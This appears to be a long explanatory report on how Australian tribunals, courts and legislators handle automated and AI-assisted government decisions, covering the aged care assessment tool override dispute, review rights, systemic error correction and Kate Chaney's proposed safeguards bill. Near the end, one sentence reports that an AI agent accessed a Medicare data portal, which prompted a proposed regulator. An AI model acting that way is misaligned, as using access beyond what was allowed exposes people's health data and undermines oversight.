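The Commonwealth Ombudsman began investigating in April 2026. According to HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026), the office at first examined complaints but not the algorithm itself, a limit critics found close to absurd.

In early June, the health minister, Mark Butler, announced a three-month "rapid review" of how the IAT sets priorities. *Human oversight not part of IAT review* (Egan, 2026) confirmed that the review would not consider the override. The department started allowing delegates to return an assessment that contains errors, but only once.

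The opposition, the Greens and Senator Pocock then sponsored a bill to restore the override. It would let assessors depart from the algorithm when, in their professional judgement, it had made an error, and require notices to explain how the tool had been used. It would also give people assessed since 1 November 2025 the right to a backdated reassessment, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool* (2026). The Senate passed the bill on 2 July, and only Labor, the governing party, voted against it.

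That morning, Rae promised a narrower alternative. A delegate could refer a case to the System Governor if they accepted that every answer was right but thought the result did not meet the person's needs. The System Governor could then choose to change the result. This would cover the retired teacher. Rae did not expect that families could start the process themselves, although they would keep their existing right to internal review. The Older Persons Advocacy Network, which supports older people in disputes, called the plan "a sensible approach" but wanted independent advocates involved and asked how people could appeal.

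The Ombudsman's report followed on 26 October. It found that the department had administered the system unreasonably, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). The department had not complied with two of the Robodebt Royal Commission's recommendations. One covered review and plain-language explanations, and also called for business rules and algorithms to be published. The other called for a body to audit automated decisions.

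The Ombudsman said the IAT was a "technological black box" unless it was made more transparent. A year earlier, a departmental official had written that it was "not a black box model" and that independent experts could examine it. Both can be true, because experts can examine only the equations that the department is willing to share. The department published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October 2026, but the Ombudsman could not yet tell whether outsiders could reproduce a person's result from it.

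The investigation is good evidence about missing safeguards, but it did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct, and the IAT's error rate remains unknown.

The three proposed remedies would give the power to different people.

| Proposal | Who could change the level | When | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate bill | The assessor | Professional judgement points to an error | Passed the Senate on 2 July 2026 |
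| Ombudsman's recommendation | The delegate | The result is clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests | The department "noted" it |
| Government's plan | The System Governor, probably on a delegate's referral | Exceptional circumstances | Expected to begin in January 2027 |

Who can substitute a level matters for internal review because a reviewer normally has the same powers as the original decision maker. If delegates can, a reviewer should be able to as well. If only the System Governor can, a reviewer may still have to affirm a result they disagree with, unless the new law lets them refer the case or use the discretion themselves. The NDIA's chief executive already has a similar power over automated decisions about disability support.

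The Ombudsman's version seems the best of the three for people seeking review. It would give the decision to an officer who already sees every case, and its test would apply to ordinary cases as well as exceptional ones. To keep decisions consistent, the department could require written reasons for each substitution and compare how often different assessment organisations used the power.

### The position in December 2026

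The bill doesn't appear to have passed the House of Representatives, where the government has a majority. In late November a parliamentary committee recommended that clinicians be able to override the algorithms, according to Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026). Yesil Science's *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026) attributes the recommendation to a Senate committee's interim report and says the committee wanted the law changed immediately.

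The rapid review should have finished in early September, but the department doesn't appear to have published the outcome. The government has since announced an independent review of how the IAT sets funding levels and priorities, and expects to publish the review's report in the first half of 2027.

For now, the Rules bind internal reviewers. Rae suggested that people already assessed should seek a reassessment, but did not promise that the new route would reopen old decisions. Someone who receives a decision on 5 December 2026 has until 2 January 2027 to request internal review, and the new route may not be open by then. They should still apply in time and check every recorded answer, because wrong answers are the only thing a reviewer can correct now.

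## What follows at the tribunal and in court

Suppose an authorised review officer (ARO) reran the AI tool on a fruit picker's case, got the same $6,800 debt and upheld it. The fruit picker could still take the dispute outside the agency. The Administrative Review Tribunal (ART) could decide afresh whether he owed the money, and he might win there without learning that the tool had spread his harvest wages over the whole year. A court would consider only whether the decision was lawful, so he might have to prove what the tool did and how the officer used it.

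### How the tribunal can correct an error it never finds

The tribunal works under the *Administrative Review Tribunal Act 2024* (2024). Section 54 gives it all the powers and discretions of the original decision maker, which lawyers call standing in the decision maker's shoes. It can affirm, vary or replace a decision, or send it back to the agency. The rules of evidence do not bind it, so a tribunal member could accept a photo of a payslip.

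A tribunal member who read the fruit picker's payslips could set the debt aside without deciding whether the tool was faulty or whether the officer trusted it too much.

The tribunal can also review some decisions made by a person who had no authority to make them, because section 12 of the Act now includes the principle from *Brian Lawlor*. If a decision has no identifiable maker, the tribunal's president can name the person best able to carry out the decision maker's duties in the case. That could help where a program raised a debt, although section 12 refers to people, not programs.

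Kyrou (2026), the tribunal's president, set out the rules on members' use of generative AI in a speech to Canadian judges. Under the code of conduct, members who are not judges must not use it to get guidance on the outcome of a case or to write any part of their reasons. They can use it for general research if they check the results.

### When hidden AI use still matters

Hidden AI use does no lasting harm to the result if the original evidence survives and settles the dispute. It matters more when the AI output is the only evidence. For example, an agency might have used AI to translate a doctor's letter and then lost the letter. A fresh decision based on the translation would repeat any mistake in it, so the tribunal would need another copy of the letter or evidence from the doctor.

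Missing evidence causes a similar problem if the agency kept only an AI summary. The applicant can usually supply the missing evidence, but only if they realise which document the summary left out.

The tribunal also decides one person's case at a time. If a risk model unfairly singled out the woman with the $3,000 debt but she does owe the money, the tribunal will normally uphold the debt, and the unequal checking will continue. The tribunal cannot use a discretion that the original decision maker lacked, such as a power to override a home care level.

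Applying to the tribunal does not automatically stop the agency from acting on its decision. Under section 32, the tribunal can suspend the decision if that is desirable to keep the review effective. Someone losing part of each payment to a disputed debt has reason to ask for a suspension early.

Once the person has applied to the tribunal, the agency generally can't change the decision unless the parties and the tribunal agree, or the tribunal sends it back. This would make it harder for an agency to cancel a debt just to avoid a ruling on its method, as one did in Madeleine Masterton's court case over Robodebt, which used arithmetic rather than AI. But other Acts can replace many of the tribunal's standard rules, so an adviser has to check the law for the particular scheme.

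### What the agency must hand over

The agency must, within 28 days of hearing about an application, give the tribunal a statement of reasons and every other relevant document it has or controls. It must normally give the applicant copies too. The statement needs the same kinds of findings, evidence and reasons as an ARO's decision letter, so "The system calculated a debt of $6,800" would not be enough.

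A note to section 23 of the Act allows the agency to give the tribunal a different statement from the one it gave the applicant. The second may be better simply because a lawyer had time to write it. But if it relies on evidence missing from the first, the applicant should ask whether the officer considered that evidence when making the decision.

No court or tribunal seems to have ruled on whether the duty to supply documents covers an officer's instructions to an AI tool, the tool's logs or its unedited output. Commonwealth law generally defines a document as any record of information, so an electronic record should qualify. The harder questions are whether the record is relevant to a fresh decision and whether the agency controls it. The answers in this table are inferences from the wording of section 23.

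| Record | Does the agency probably have to supply it? |
|---|---|
| AI summary or recommendation on the person's file | Yes |
| The officer's instructions and the unedited output | Yes, if the output is evidence or the person disputes it |
| Log of which documents the officer opened | Often not, because it doesn't show whether the person owes money |
| Risk score that selected the case | Unclear; yes if the agency relies on it as evidence |
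| Logs held by a software supplier | Yes if they are relevant and the agency's contract lets it demand them |
| Chat history in an officer's private account | Unclear, because the agency may not control it |

An applicant who can't tell whether such records exist can ask the tribunal to request them. Section 26 sets a lower threshold, that a document "may be relevant", and lets the tribunal request a whole class of documents. A useful request would cover "all output from any software that summarised, scored or assessed the applicant's income". The tribunal can also order the agency to give a fuller explanation of its findings and evidence.

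Legal privilege and the general rules protecting government secrets do not excuse an agency from most of these duties. A public interest certificate can keep a document from the applicant, and the tribunal can restrict who sees commercially sensitive material.

The Digital Transformation Agency advises agencies to have someone who can answer a tribunal's questions about an AI system. Agencies have no legal duty to follow this advice, but the Act requires them to use their best endeavours to help the tribunal reach the correct or preferable decision. The department does not usually attend a first social security review, but the tribunal can order an absent agency to appear or answer in writing, and can also summon a witness.

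If the agency sends an outside expert to explain the system, the expert may also have used AI. According to Kyrou, courts and tribunals now typically require experts to ask permission before using AI in a report, or to disclose that they used it, name the tool and verify the results. In the Federal Court, a practice note of 16 April 2026 requires disclosure when generative AI summarised or analysed information that a witness relies on. An officer who gave evidence about the fruit picker's income after reading only an AI summary would therefore have to disclose the summary.

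### Getting a case heard

Where the law requires an internal review before the tribunal's review, a slow internal review delays both. If an agency misses a time limit set by law for doing something, section 16 treats it as having refused to do it. This does not help a Centrelink applicant whose ARO has no legal deadline. For such cases, the Act refers to the Ombudsman Act 1976, under which the Ombudsman can certify that a delay is unreasonable.

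Tribunal time limits vary between schemes, but the standard period runs until at least 28 days after the decision. The tribunal can extend the period, even after it has expired, if that is reasonable in all the circumstances. A person who discovers months later that AI misread their records has a sensible argument for an extension, especially if the agency's letter suggested that an officer had checked the records. It is still safer to apply on time and ask about the AI afterwards.

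The tribunal must dismiss an application if no law makes the decision reviewable. A risk score or an automated choice of which file to check will rarely be reviewable on its own, so the person normally has to wait and challenge the resulting debt, refusal or cancellation.

Courts have similar limits. Most people seeking judicial review of a Commonwealth decision use the Administrative Decisions (Judicial Review) Act 1977 (ADJR Act). They generally have 28 days after receiving written reasons, though the court can allow more time. The court can refuse to hear a case if another law provides an adequate review, so a judge will probably ask someone with a simple dispute about payslips why they did not go to the tribunal.

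### What a person must prove in court

A court normally looks at the most recent decision. If an ARO has replaced the officer's decision, a fault in the officer's use of AI matters only if the ARO repeated it or the law still requires something that the ARO could not supply. After a tribunal decision, the fault is even less likely to matter, because the appeal is about whether the tribunal made a legal mistake.

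The error usually also has to matter to the outcome. In *LPDT*, a 2024 migration case that did not involve AI, the High Court asked whether there was a realistic possibility that the decision could have been different without the error. The woman with the $3,000 debt would struggle to meet that test if her payslips plainly showed that she owed that amount.

To claim that a program raised the debt without authority, she would have to prove that no officer decided it and that no law or valid arrangement allowed the program to do so, but not that the program made a mistake. Under *Pintarich*, however, if nobody reached a conclusion, there might be no decision for the ADJR Act to cover. She might then need a declaration that the agency has no basis for demanding the money. A fresh decision by an ARO who holds the power normally ends this claim, unless Parliament gave nobody the power.

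**Irrelevant considerations.** An officer must not rely on something that the Act expressly or implicitly rules out. If a risk model used the woman's country of birth, she would have to show that this affected her score and that the officer gave the score weight in deciding the debt. It is often easier to prove that the officer failed to consider something the Act requires, such as her income in a particular fortnight. She could point to a payslip in the file and to reasons that ignore it. Both claims fail if the ARO disregards the score and considers the payslip.

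**Unreasonableness** requires the least evidence about AI, because the court asks whether the decision has an intelligible justification. The fruit picker would need only his payslips and the agency's calculation. In Amato, a case about the rule-based Robodebt system, the judge found that the decision maker "could not have been satisfied" that the alleged debt was owed, according to iTnews' *Federal Court bins Robodebt's defective algorithm*. The government had agreed to the orders, so the case gives little guidance on more complicated software. This claim fails if the ARO bases a new decision on proper evidence instead of the same average.

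**Procedural fairness.** The woman would have to prove that the agency relied on significant information against her without giving her a fair chance to answer it. An undisclosed AI finding that she had a second employer would be a good example. If she had seen and answered all the evidence behind the finding, the agency's failure to tell her it had used AI would probably not be unfair. Internal review usually cures the unfairness if the ARO shows her the finding and considers her answer with an open mind.

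A person can claim **fettered discretion** when an officer treats a policy or recommendation as binding although the law leaves a choice. The best evidence would be an instruction to accept every AI recommendation. Figures showing that officers accepted 998 of 1,000 recommendations would be weaker evidence, since nearly all the recommendations may have been right. The ARO can cure this fault by considering the person's own circumstances, unless the ARO is under the same instruction. A person cannot make this claim where the law removes the choice, as it does for home care levels.

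**Failure to decide personally.** She would have to show that the authorised officer in substance handed the decision to the tool, even though the officer's name is on the letter. The officer's instructions, the time spent on the file and identical wording could all help. Lawyers Weekly's *AAT member criticised for significant cut and paste in immigration matter* reports a similar student visa case that did not involve AI. Judge Val Gostencnik held that the former tribunal had "failed to bring its own independent mind to the review" because a member had copied so much from the government's submissions. Copying a whole AI draft invites the same criticism, but pasting in a standard paragraph does not show that nobody thought about the case. If the ARO reads the evidence and reaches an independent view, the first officer's failure no longer matters much.

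### Rulings so far

No Australian tribunal or court appears to have ruled in 2025 or 2026 on whether an agency used AI lawfully in making a decision. The tribunal does not publish every decision, so a minor ruling could have gone unnoticed. Kyrou said in June 2026 that he knew of no case criticising an Australian judge or tribunal member for using AI to decide, but that is a separate issue from agencies' use of it. The lack of rulings is poor evidence that agencies are using AI lawfully, because people can't challenge the use of AI if they don't know about it, and the tribunal can correct a debt without examining the software.

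Canadian courts have gone further, mostly in cases about Chinook, software that helps immigration officers process applications. In *Haghshenas*, a man argued that AI had contributed to the refusal of his work permit. According to the International Bar Association's *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making*, the judge found on the evidence that a visa officer had made the decision, and held that the decision's reasonableness did not depend on whether AI was used.

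Another Canadian case, *Mehrara*, tested whether people can get more information about the Chinook software. Officers used one part of it to sort applicants' details into columns and another to choose from ready-made reasons for refusal, which they could adapt. The applicants argued that Chinook had fettered the officer's discretion and that the government's record was incomplete without an explanation of how the software was used. *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, on the public law blog Administrative Law Matters, explains that the judge did not accept that their court case was the place to get that information.

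Law360 Canada concludes that broad attacks on automation have generally failed, while people who identified a specific flaw in the reasoning have done better. Canadian rulings do not bind Australian courts, but the lesson probably applies in Australia too, so arguing that the officer ignored a particular payslip, for example, is stronger than arguing that the officer used AI.

New Zealand's Court of Appeal considered an automated justice ministry system that produced inaccurate criminal history reports. A lawyer quoted in NBR's *Appeal Court ruling a warning to Govt on AI use, lawyer says* thinks the ruling means people can challenge decisions generated by AI.

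### Fewer hearings since May 2026

On 5 February 2026 Parliament gave the tribunal more power to decide cases from documents alone. The law firm article *No hearing?* (Hall & Wilcox, 2026) explains that the tribunal can now skip a hearing if it can adequately decide the issues without the parties present and skipping the hearing seems reasonable. It must first let the participating parties comment on going without a hearing, and they must still have a fair chance to present their case. The government expects the tribunal to use this power mainly in cases involving simple facts or objective criteria.

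The tribunal must now decide some temporary visa cases without an oral hearing. It invites written evidence and submissions, and must dismiss the application if the person doesn't reply in time. The Administrative Review Tribunal's *Upcoming changes affecting temporary visa refusal reviews* identified student visa refusals as the first group. The changes began on 18 May, according to Aussizz Group, a migration agency.

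The government wanted faster and cheaper decisions, as Robbie (2026) reports in *New laws give ART greater flexibility to decide cases without hearings*. That is a reasonable aim where both sides have the same complete documents. Deciding without a hearing is riskier where AI helped prepare the file, because documents that the AI left out may be missing. The fruit picker might mention at a hearing that he worked only during the harvest, but not think to write it down. If the tribunal proposes to decide his case without a hearing, he should explain what he could add in person and ask for the original records behind any summary.

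### The 2026 amendment bill

The Administrative and Judicial Review Legislation Amendment Bill 2026 would make a second set of changes. It would let the tribunal's president authorise registrars, who are staff rather than members, to dismiss applications with no reasonable prospects of success. In migration cases, members could give their reasons aloud and write them down only on request. Some migration applicants would also have to verify their identity or lose their case.

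The opposition supports the bill. In *Administrative and Judicial Review Legislation Amendment Bill 2026*, a speech to Parliament, opposition MP Wallace (2026) said the tribunal had more than 131,000 cases on 31 May, about twice as many as five years earlier, and was finishing only 43 per cent of applications within 12 months. Wallace said giving procedural work to registrars would free members to decide cases, and that more than nine in ten of the 112 registrars had qualifications in law, dispute resolution or both. Wallace wanted the tribunal to report how many cases registrars dismissed and how many of those dismissals were later overturned.

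The Law Council accepts that the tribunal needs to be more efficient and supports some of the bill. Its president told a Senate inquiry that members should decide whether a case is hopeless, because they are appointed through a rigorous merit-based process and registrars are not. Taylor (2026) reports in *Law Council of Australia notes equity issues in ART reform bill* that if Parliament lets registrars decide, the Council wants to limit the power to experienced, legally qualified registrars and give applicants a right to be heard first.

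That safeguard would be particularly useful in a case involving AI, because a polished AI summary can make a good application look hopeless. A registrar who relied on one might dismiss the fruit picker's case before anyone read his payslips.

The Asylum Seeker Resource Centre's *Submission to Senate Legal and Constitutional Affairs Committee* opposes the registrars' new power, the identity checks and the plan for spoken reasons. A migration applicant would have 14 days to request written reasons, and the tribunal would normally have another 14 days to provide them. The 35-day limit for going to court would run from the spoken decision, so someone who asked for written reasons on the last day could have only a week after receiving them to find a lawyer and identify a legal error.

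Written reasons can already take much longer than that. In a visa case decided by the Federal Court of Australia (2026), the tribunal decided on 6 June 2025 but did not give the applicant written reasons until 19 September, 15 weeks later. Under the bill, the tribunal would still have to give written reasons in social security, aged care and disability support cases, so the woman with the $3,000 debt would remain entitled to them.

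The House of Representatives was still debating the bill on 18 August 2026, and it is unclear whether Parliament has since passed it. The Federal Register of Legislation lists a version of the tribunal's Act that applied from 18 May to 26 November 2026, which suggests that an amendment took effect on 27 November. That amendment may not have come from this bill, so anyone applying now should check the current version of the Act.

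## Correcting the error for everyone affected, and proposals for a binding law

The authorised review officer (ARO) who cancelled the fruit picker's $6,800 debt corrected only that case. The AI tool had probably spread other seasonal workers' wages over the year as well. Each of their debts would stand until the worker asked for a review or someone at the agency looked for other affected cases.

### Why most errors survive individual review

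On average, the number of errors that individual review corrects is:

faulty decisions × share that people take to review × share of errors that reviewers catch

Suppose the tool raised 10,000 faulty debts, 3 per cent of the people affected asked for a formal review, and AROs caught the error in 80 per cent of those cases. These figures are invented, but they can be used to compare ways of improving the result.

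| What changes | Calculation | Debts corrected | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10,000 × 0.03 × 0.80 | 240 | 9,760 |
| AROs catch every error | 10,000 × 0.03 × 1.00 | 300 | 9,700 |
| Twice as many people ask | 10,000 × 0.06 × 0.80 | 480 | 9,520 |
| The agency searches its files and corrects 90 per cent | 10,000 × 0.90 | 9,000 | 1,000 |

Reviewers who made no mistakes would help only 60 more people, because nobody would ask for a review of the other 9,700 debts. The share of people who seek review may also be lower than three per cent when nobody has disclosed the AI error.

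Carney calculated that only about one in 2,000 debts from Robodebt, which used arithmetic rather than AI, reached the tribunal. These cases made up about 1 per cent of the tribunal's first-level social security work.

The tribunal ruled that Robodebt was unlawful in around 210 first-level decisions, and the government did not appeal against any of them. First-level hearings and reasons were private, whereas an appeal would have produced a public ruling that the agency had to apply to everyone. The Royal Commission found that officials had avoided appeals for that reason. The agency could therefore lose individual cases and continue to average other people's income.

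Automation also produces new errors faster than reviewers can deal with old ones. Officials working by hand had raised about 20,000 debts a year, and Robodebt raised 20,000 a week. If an ARO had decided the first complaint in 49 days, the agency's current target, the scheme would have raised another 140,000 debts by then.

### What an agency should do after finding a fault

No general Commonwealth law appears to require an agency that finds a system fault in one person's case to look for the same fault in other people's cases. To do this properly, an agency would need to stop the harm, identify similar cases, correct them, repair the damage and report what happened.

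The agency should stop the tool from recommending debts, and stop collecting the ones it has already recommended, without waiting to prove each one wrong. A few months' delay in collecting a valid debt costs the government little, while deductions for a false one can leave a person short of rent. If the same tool also approves payments, switching it off could leave people with no income while applications pile up, so officers would have to take over that work first.

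Next, the agency has to find the other cases. If each file carries a tag showing which tool and version the officer used, the agency can start with a database search. Suppose the tool recommended 50,000 debts, and a search for identical earnings in every fortnight finds 8,000 suspicious ones. Officers should then check a random sample of the remaining 42,000, because the search may have missed some. If 4 in a sample of 400 are wrong, the best estimate is that 1 per cent of the remainder, or 420 debts, are also wrong. With so few errors in the sample, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 100 to 1,100, so the agency has good reason to take a larger sample or widen the search.

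If an AI tool left out payslips at random, a pattern search would not find the affected files, so the agency might have to reopen every file that relied on the tool's summaries.

The agency should then correct the debts without waiting for requests. Section 126 of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 lets the Secretary review a decision without an application. Each person should receive a new decision with reasons and review rights, because the correction could also be wrong. If the original fault worked in someone's favour, an officer should consider that person's circumstances, and any power to waive the debt, before asking for repayment. The agency should also check whether the usual limits on back pay would stop it from repaying people in full. If they would, it could offer compensation or ask the government to change the law.

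Besides refunding the fruit picker, the agency would need to restore his payment if it had cancelled it, and call off any debt collector it had sent after him. The technical team should fix the tool and test it on old cases with known answers, including some from seasonal workers, before anyone uses it again.

The agency should tell AROs about the fault on the day it confirms it, because they may otherwise keep upholding incorrect debts. It should also tell the people affected, the Ombudsman and the tribunal. A public report should state how many files the agency searched, how many decisions it changed and how many people it could not reach. Without these figures, a statement that the issue is "resolved" could mean only that the software now works, while 9,000 people still have incorrect debts.

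### How the tribunal can raise a wider problem

Under the Act that set up the Administrative Review Tribunal (ART) in 2024, the president's functions include referring systemic issues in the tribunal's cases, those that go beyond one person's case, to ministers, agencies and the Administrative Review Council. An agency that receives a referral has three months to report to the Council on what it has done. The tribunal and the Council must both cover referrals in their annual reports.

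Publicity is the main pressure on the agency. Carney points out that nothing guarantees the agency will meet the deadline or fix the problem. He still sees the process as a considerable advance on the situation under the old tribunal and in the United Kingdom, where one researcher found such feedback "virtually non-existent".

The tribunal can also refer a significant case to its guidance and appeals panel of senior members. Other members, apart from judges, must have regard to the panel's rulings. That should make later tribunal decisions more consistent, but it doesn't oblige Services Australia to reopen old files.

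The tribunal can now publish anonymised reasons for important social security decisions, which makes it harder for an agency to lose a case without the public knowing. It had finalised 4,358 social security matters by the end of June 2025 and published reasons for 104 decisions by the end of July. What the public learns therefore depends heavily on which decisions the tribunal chooses to publish.

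### The income apportionment referral

The first systemic referral, on 16 December 2024, concerned software that divided people's earnings between payment periods. The software applied fixed rules and did not use AI. An employer's pay fortnight often overlaps two Centrelink fortnights, and Services Australia's systems misapplied the law on how to split the pay between them. Carney puts the resulting overpayments and underpayments at 100,000 or more.

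In a simplified example, a cleaner's pay fortnight overlaps two Centrelink fortnights by a week each, and she works all her shifts in the first week. Her full Centrelink payment is $800 a fortnight, and it falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $150. Spreading her wages evenly across the two weeks can make her payment too high or too low.

| Her wages | Total reduction if the system spreads them evenly | Correct reduction | Result |
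|---|---|---|---|
| $1,400 | $275 + $275 = $550 | $625 | The agency overpays her by $75 |
| $2,600 | $575 + $575 = $1,150 | $800, her whole payment for one fortnight | The agency underpays her by $350 |

A senior panel of the former tribunal ruled on the method in 2024, and the department then suspended recovery of the overpayments involved. Carney considers that response reasonably prompt and praises the tribunal for referring the issue quickly. But the Commonwealth Ombudsman had already published a report on income apportionment in August 2023, 16 months before the referral.

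On 31 March 2025 the Council declined to hold an inquiry. An inquiry could not have settled the legal question, which the courts had yet to decide. The panel and the Full Federal Court reached different views on how to correct the errors. In 2026 the High Court held that income counts in the fortnight when the person received it if the decision maker knows when that was but cannot establish when the person earned it.

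The Council could still have asked why the error lasted so long and how the agency should find everyone it affected. The referral put the problem on the public record, but Parliament corrected the error for everyone by passing a retrospective law in 2025. The government also set up a compensation scheme, which Carney calls arbitrary.

An agency or government can also decide that a correction would cost too much. Universal Credit, the United Kingdom's main working-age benefit, had a similar problem with earnings that straddled payment periods. After adverse findings, the UK government refused to change the general scheme, saying that rebuilding it would be too expensive.

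### The cancellations the tribunal did not detect

The tribunal can refer a problem only if it notices it. In April 2022 a change in the law let officials choose whether to cancel a job seeker's payment for not meeting certain obligations. But rule-based software, not AI, kept cancelling payments as if officials had no choice. According to Carney, the tribunal neither detected nor referred the problem.

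The number of people involved may help explain this. The Ombudsman's investigation covered 964 people. If they had sought external review as rarely as people with Robodebt debts did, the expected number of tribunal cases would have been:

964 ÷ 2,000 ≈ 0.5.

People whose payments were cancelled may have been more likely to apply for review than people who received debt letters, because losing a whole payment is more urgent. But a tribunal member who saw one case would have seen that the person had apparently missed an obligation and the system had responded as programmed. Nobody had considered whether to cancel the payment, a fault that is much easier to see by comparing the software with the amended Act than by reading one file.

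The new referral power also arrived too late. The employment department paused the cancellations in July 2024, about ten months after it recognised the problem. The ART opened that October, and the former tribunal had no equivalent process. The case is therefore stronger evidence that systems need routine audits than that the new power doesn't work.

In December 2025, the department promised that public servants would always take part in decisions to penalise job seekers under these rules. It planned to restart some of the paused measures from 26 October 2026.

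### From recommendation 17.1 to the July 2026 commitment

Two of the Robodebt Royal Commission's recommendations dealt directly with automated decisions. In Recommendation 17.1, the commission said the Commonwealth "should consider" a consistent legal framework for automation in government services. The recommendation covered review, plain-language explanations and expert access to algorithms. In Recommendation 17.2, the commission proposed a body to monitor and audit automated systems.

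The wording left the government room to delay. It could accept a recommendation to consider a law and then consider it for years.

A public consultation ran from 13 November 2024 to 15 January 2025. Officials spoke with 46 stakeholders and received more than 40 submissions and 20 survey responses, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2024). In August 2025 the department said it would use the feedback to help implement recommendation 17.1.

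While that work continued, individual Acts set their own safeguards. The Attorney-General's Department noted that recent laws authorising automation usually include some, and cited a 2024 law on a register of text message senders as an example with a fuller set. This approach can work well for a new scheme, but it doesn't help someone whose payment depends on an older Act.

Carney has two main objections to the consultation paper. It asked what safeguards agencies should follow but neglected the question of who would monitor and enforce them. It also asked how to balance transparency against protecting sensitive information about systems, although he believes the Royal Commission deliberately recommended transparency in social services without any such balancing.

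On 20 July 2026 the government committed to developing a framework to regulate automated decisions in federal agencies. iTnews reports that the framework was one of five AI safety priorities. Seven weeks later, a spokesperson for Attorney-General Michelle Rowland said her department was still consulting, to make sure the framework was "appropriate, effective, and durable". The government does not appear to have published a draft since then.

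### Kate Chaney's bill

Kate Chaney, an independent MP, introduced her own bill, the Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill, on 7 September 2026. It would apply to significant automated administrative action across Commonwealth agencies, whether or not AI was involved. The parliamentary tracking website OPAX gives a machine-written summary of the bill's provisions in *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), and Chaney describes its aims in *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026).

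Under the proposals, agencies would have to notify people affected by an automated decision and give them a meaningful explanation. This would go further than the privacy rule that starts on 10 December 2026, which requires only a general entry in a privacy policy. It would also be compulsory, unlike the Digital Transformation Agency's advice on AI notices.

The woman with the $3,000 debt would clearly benefit if a program had raised it alone. Her position is less certain if an AI system recommended the debt and an officer signed the letter, because it would depend on whether "automated" action includes a recommendation that a person adopts. If it doesn't, an agency could avoid the duty by having an officer sign each letter. The Digital Transformation Agency's test avoids this gap by including output likely to influence an officer, and a binding law could use the same wording.

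The bill would require that a person be able to override a high-risk system. It would also prevent agencies from automating discretionary judgments, with some exceptions. If such a law had applied to home care funding, assessors and reviewers might have been able to change a funding level they believed was wrong.

An override is of little use if officers rarely feel able to depart from the computer's result. In *Use of automated decision making by government consultation paper submission*, the Commonwealth Ombudsman agrees that human intervention is among the most effective safeguards but warns that having "a human in the loop" can be deceptive. An agency should therefore record how often officers use the override and test whether they use it when a result is plainly wrong.

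The Office of Parliamentary Counsel (2026) advises officials preparing legislation to consider whether a person can seek merits review of a decision that replaces a computer's result, and how the power to replace a result fits with any duty to review decisions personally. If a program calculates the woman's debt as $3,000 and an officer replaces it with $2,000, she should still be able to ask an ARO to review the $2,000 figure. The ARO should have the same power to depart from the program's result as the first officer did.

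The two descriptions of the bill differ on review. Chaney promises "a fast, genuine right to review", while OPAX records that the bill preserves avenues for reviewing decisions, which is a smaller change. Preserving those avenues would not help someone whose scheme gives no right to internal review. A Centrelink applicant would also still face an open-ended wait unless the law set a time limit for AROs or let the applicant go to the tribunal when the agency missed one.

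Other parts of the bill would deal with faults that no applicant has noticed. Agencies would have to assess the risks before automating an action, the Ombudsman could review and audit systems, and a public register would list them. Neither Chaney nor OPAX describes a duty to find and correct similar cases after an audit finds a fault. Such a duty would be worth adding, since an Ombudsman's recommendation does not itself cancel a debt.

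The register would settle basic facts, such as how many agencies use automated decision-making. Kate Chaney MP's *Push for path to appeal computer-determined health care* (2026) and the Kyabram Free Press' *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* both state that at least 23 do. But 23 is the number of agencies the privacy regulator reviewed because they had authority to use it, not the number known to use it.

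Kate Chaney MP accepts that automation can make routine decisions faster and more consistent, and leave public servants more time for complex cases. In her policy paper, *Automated Decision-Making in Government*, she argues that without public trust the government will find it much harder to introduce more automation. More than 80 per cent of the people she surveyed were uncomfortable with automated government decisions about them. But they were constituents in one electorate who chose to take part, so the figure is weak evidence about Australians in general.

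The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026) reports that organisations representing older people and people with disability support stronger safeguards. Patricia Sparrow, chief executive of Council on the Ageing, objected to agencies using these systems now and "promising to work out the rules tomorrow".

The government is unlikely to support the bill while it develops its own framework, and without government support the bill will probably fail. OPAX lists five other bills that Chaney has sponsored since 2023. Four have dropped off Parliament's list of business and the fifth is still on it. The new bill may matter more as a draft for the Attorney-General's Department, which could copy it or would have to explain why it didn't.

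### What kind of law

A general law would apply the same duties to every program that makes or shapes a decision. Chaney's bill takes this approach, as did the 2024 consultation. The case for it is that Robodebt, the apportionment error and the unlawful cancellations all came from ordinary software, so a law limited to AI would have missed all three. Such a law would also encourage arguments about whether a particular program was AI.

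Supporters of AI-specific duties can reply that a general law would be too vague about problems that ordinary software rarely causes. For example, rerunning a language model may not reproduce the result an officer saw, so the agency would need to keep the original output, the officer's instructions to the model and the model's version number. Requiring the same records for a spreadsheet that adds up payslips would create work for no benefit. A general law could still include extra record-keeping rules for AI, so the two approaches are compatible.

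In 2024 the government proposed mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings, but later dropped its plan for a separate AI law. In November 2026 it proposed an AI safety regulator after an AI agent accessed a Medicare data portal, according to iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*. A regulator created in response to such an incident might never examine a fixed formula that miscalculates people's payments.

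Risk tiers impose stricter duties on systems that could do more harm. The consultation asked whether safeguards should vary this way, and the Human Technology Institute's *HTI submission Use of ADM by Government* (2025) addresses the question. Chaney's bill partly adopts the idea by applying its override requirement only to high-risk automation. The practical argument for tiers is that auditors have limited time and should spend more of it on a system that cancels income support than on one that issues low-risk drone certificates.

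Carney rejects risk tiers for welfare. The apportionment errors were often small in any one fortnight, so an agency might have rated the software low risk, yet they built up into a failure on the scale of Robodebt. An invented error of $20 a fortnight for 100,000 people comes to $52 million a year:

$20 × 26 × 100,000 = $52,000,000.

He also doubts that officials can judge which losses matter to people with little money. An accusation of owing even a small debt may hurt someone living close to poverty more than someone better off.

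A defender of tiers could answer the first objection by rating the whole system, including how many people it affects and for how long. Parliament could answer much of the second by placing every system that cuts a payment or raises a debt in the highest tier. But letting agencies choose the tier themselves could be a problem, because in the Commonwealth Ombudsman's experience they sometimes struggle to identify effects outside their own area of responsibility. Carney limits his argument to human services and accepts that more varied rules may suit areas such as commerce and customs.

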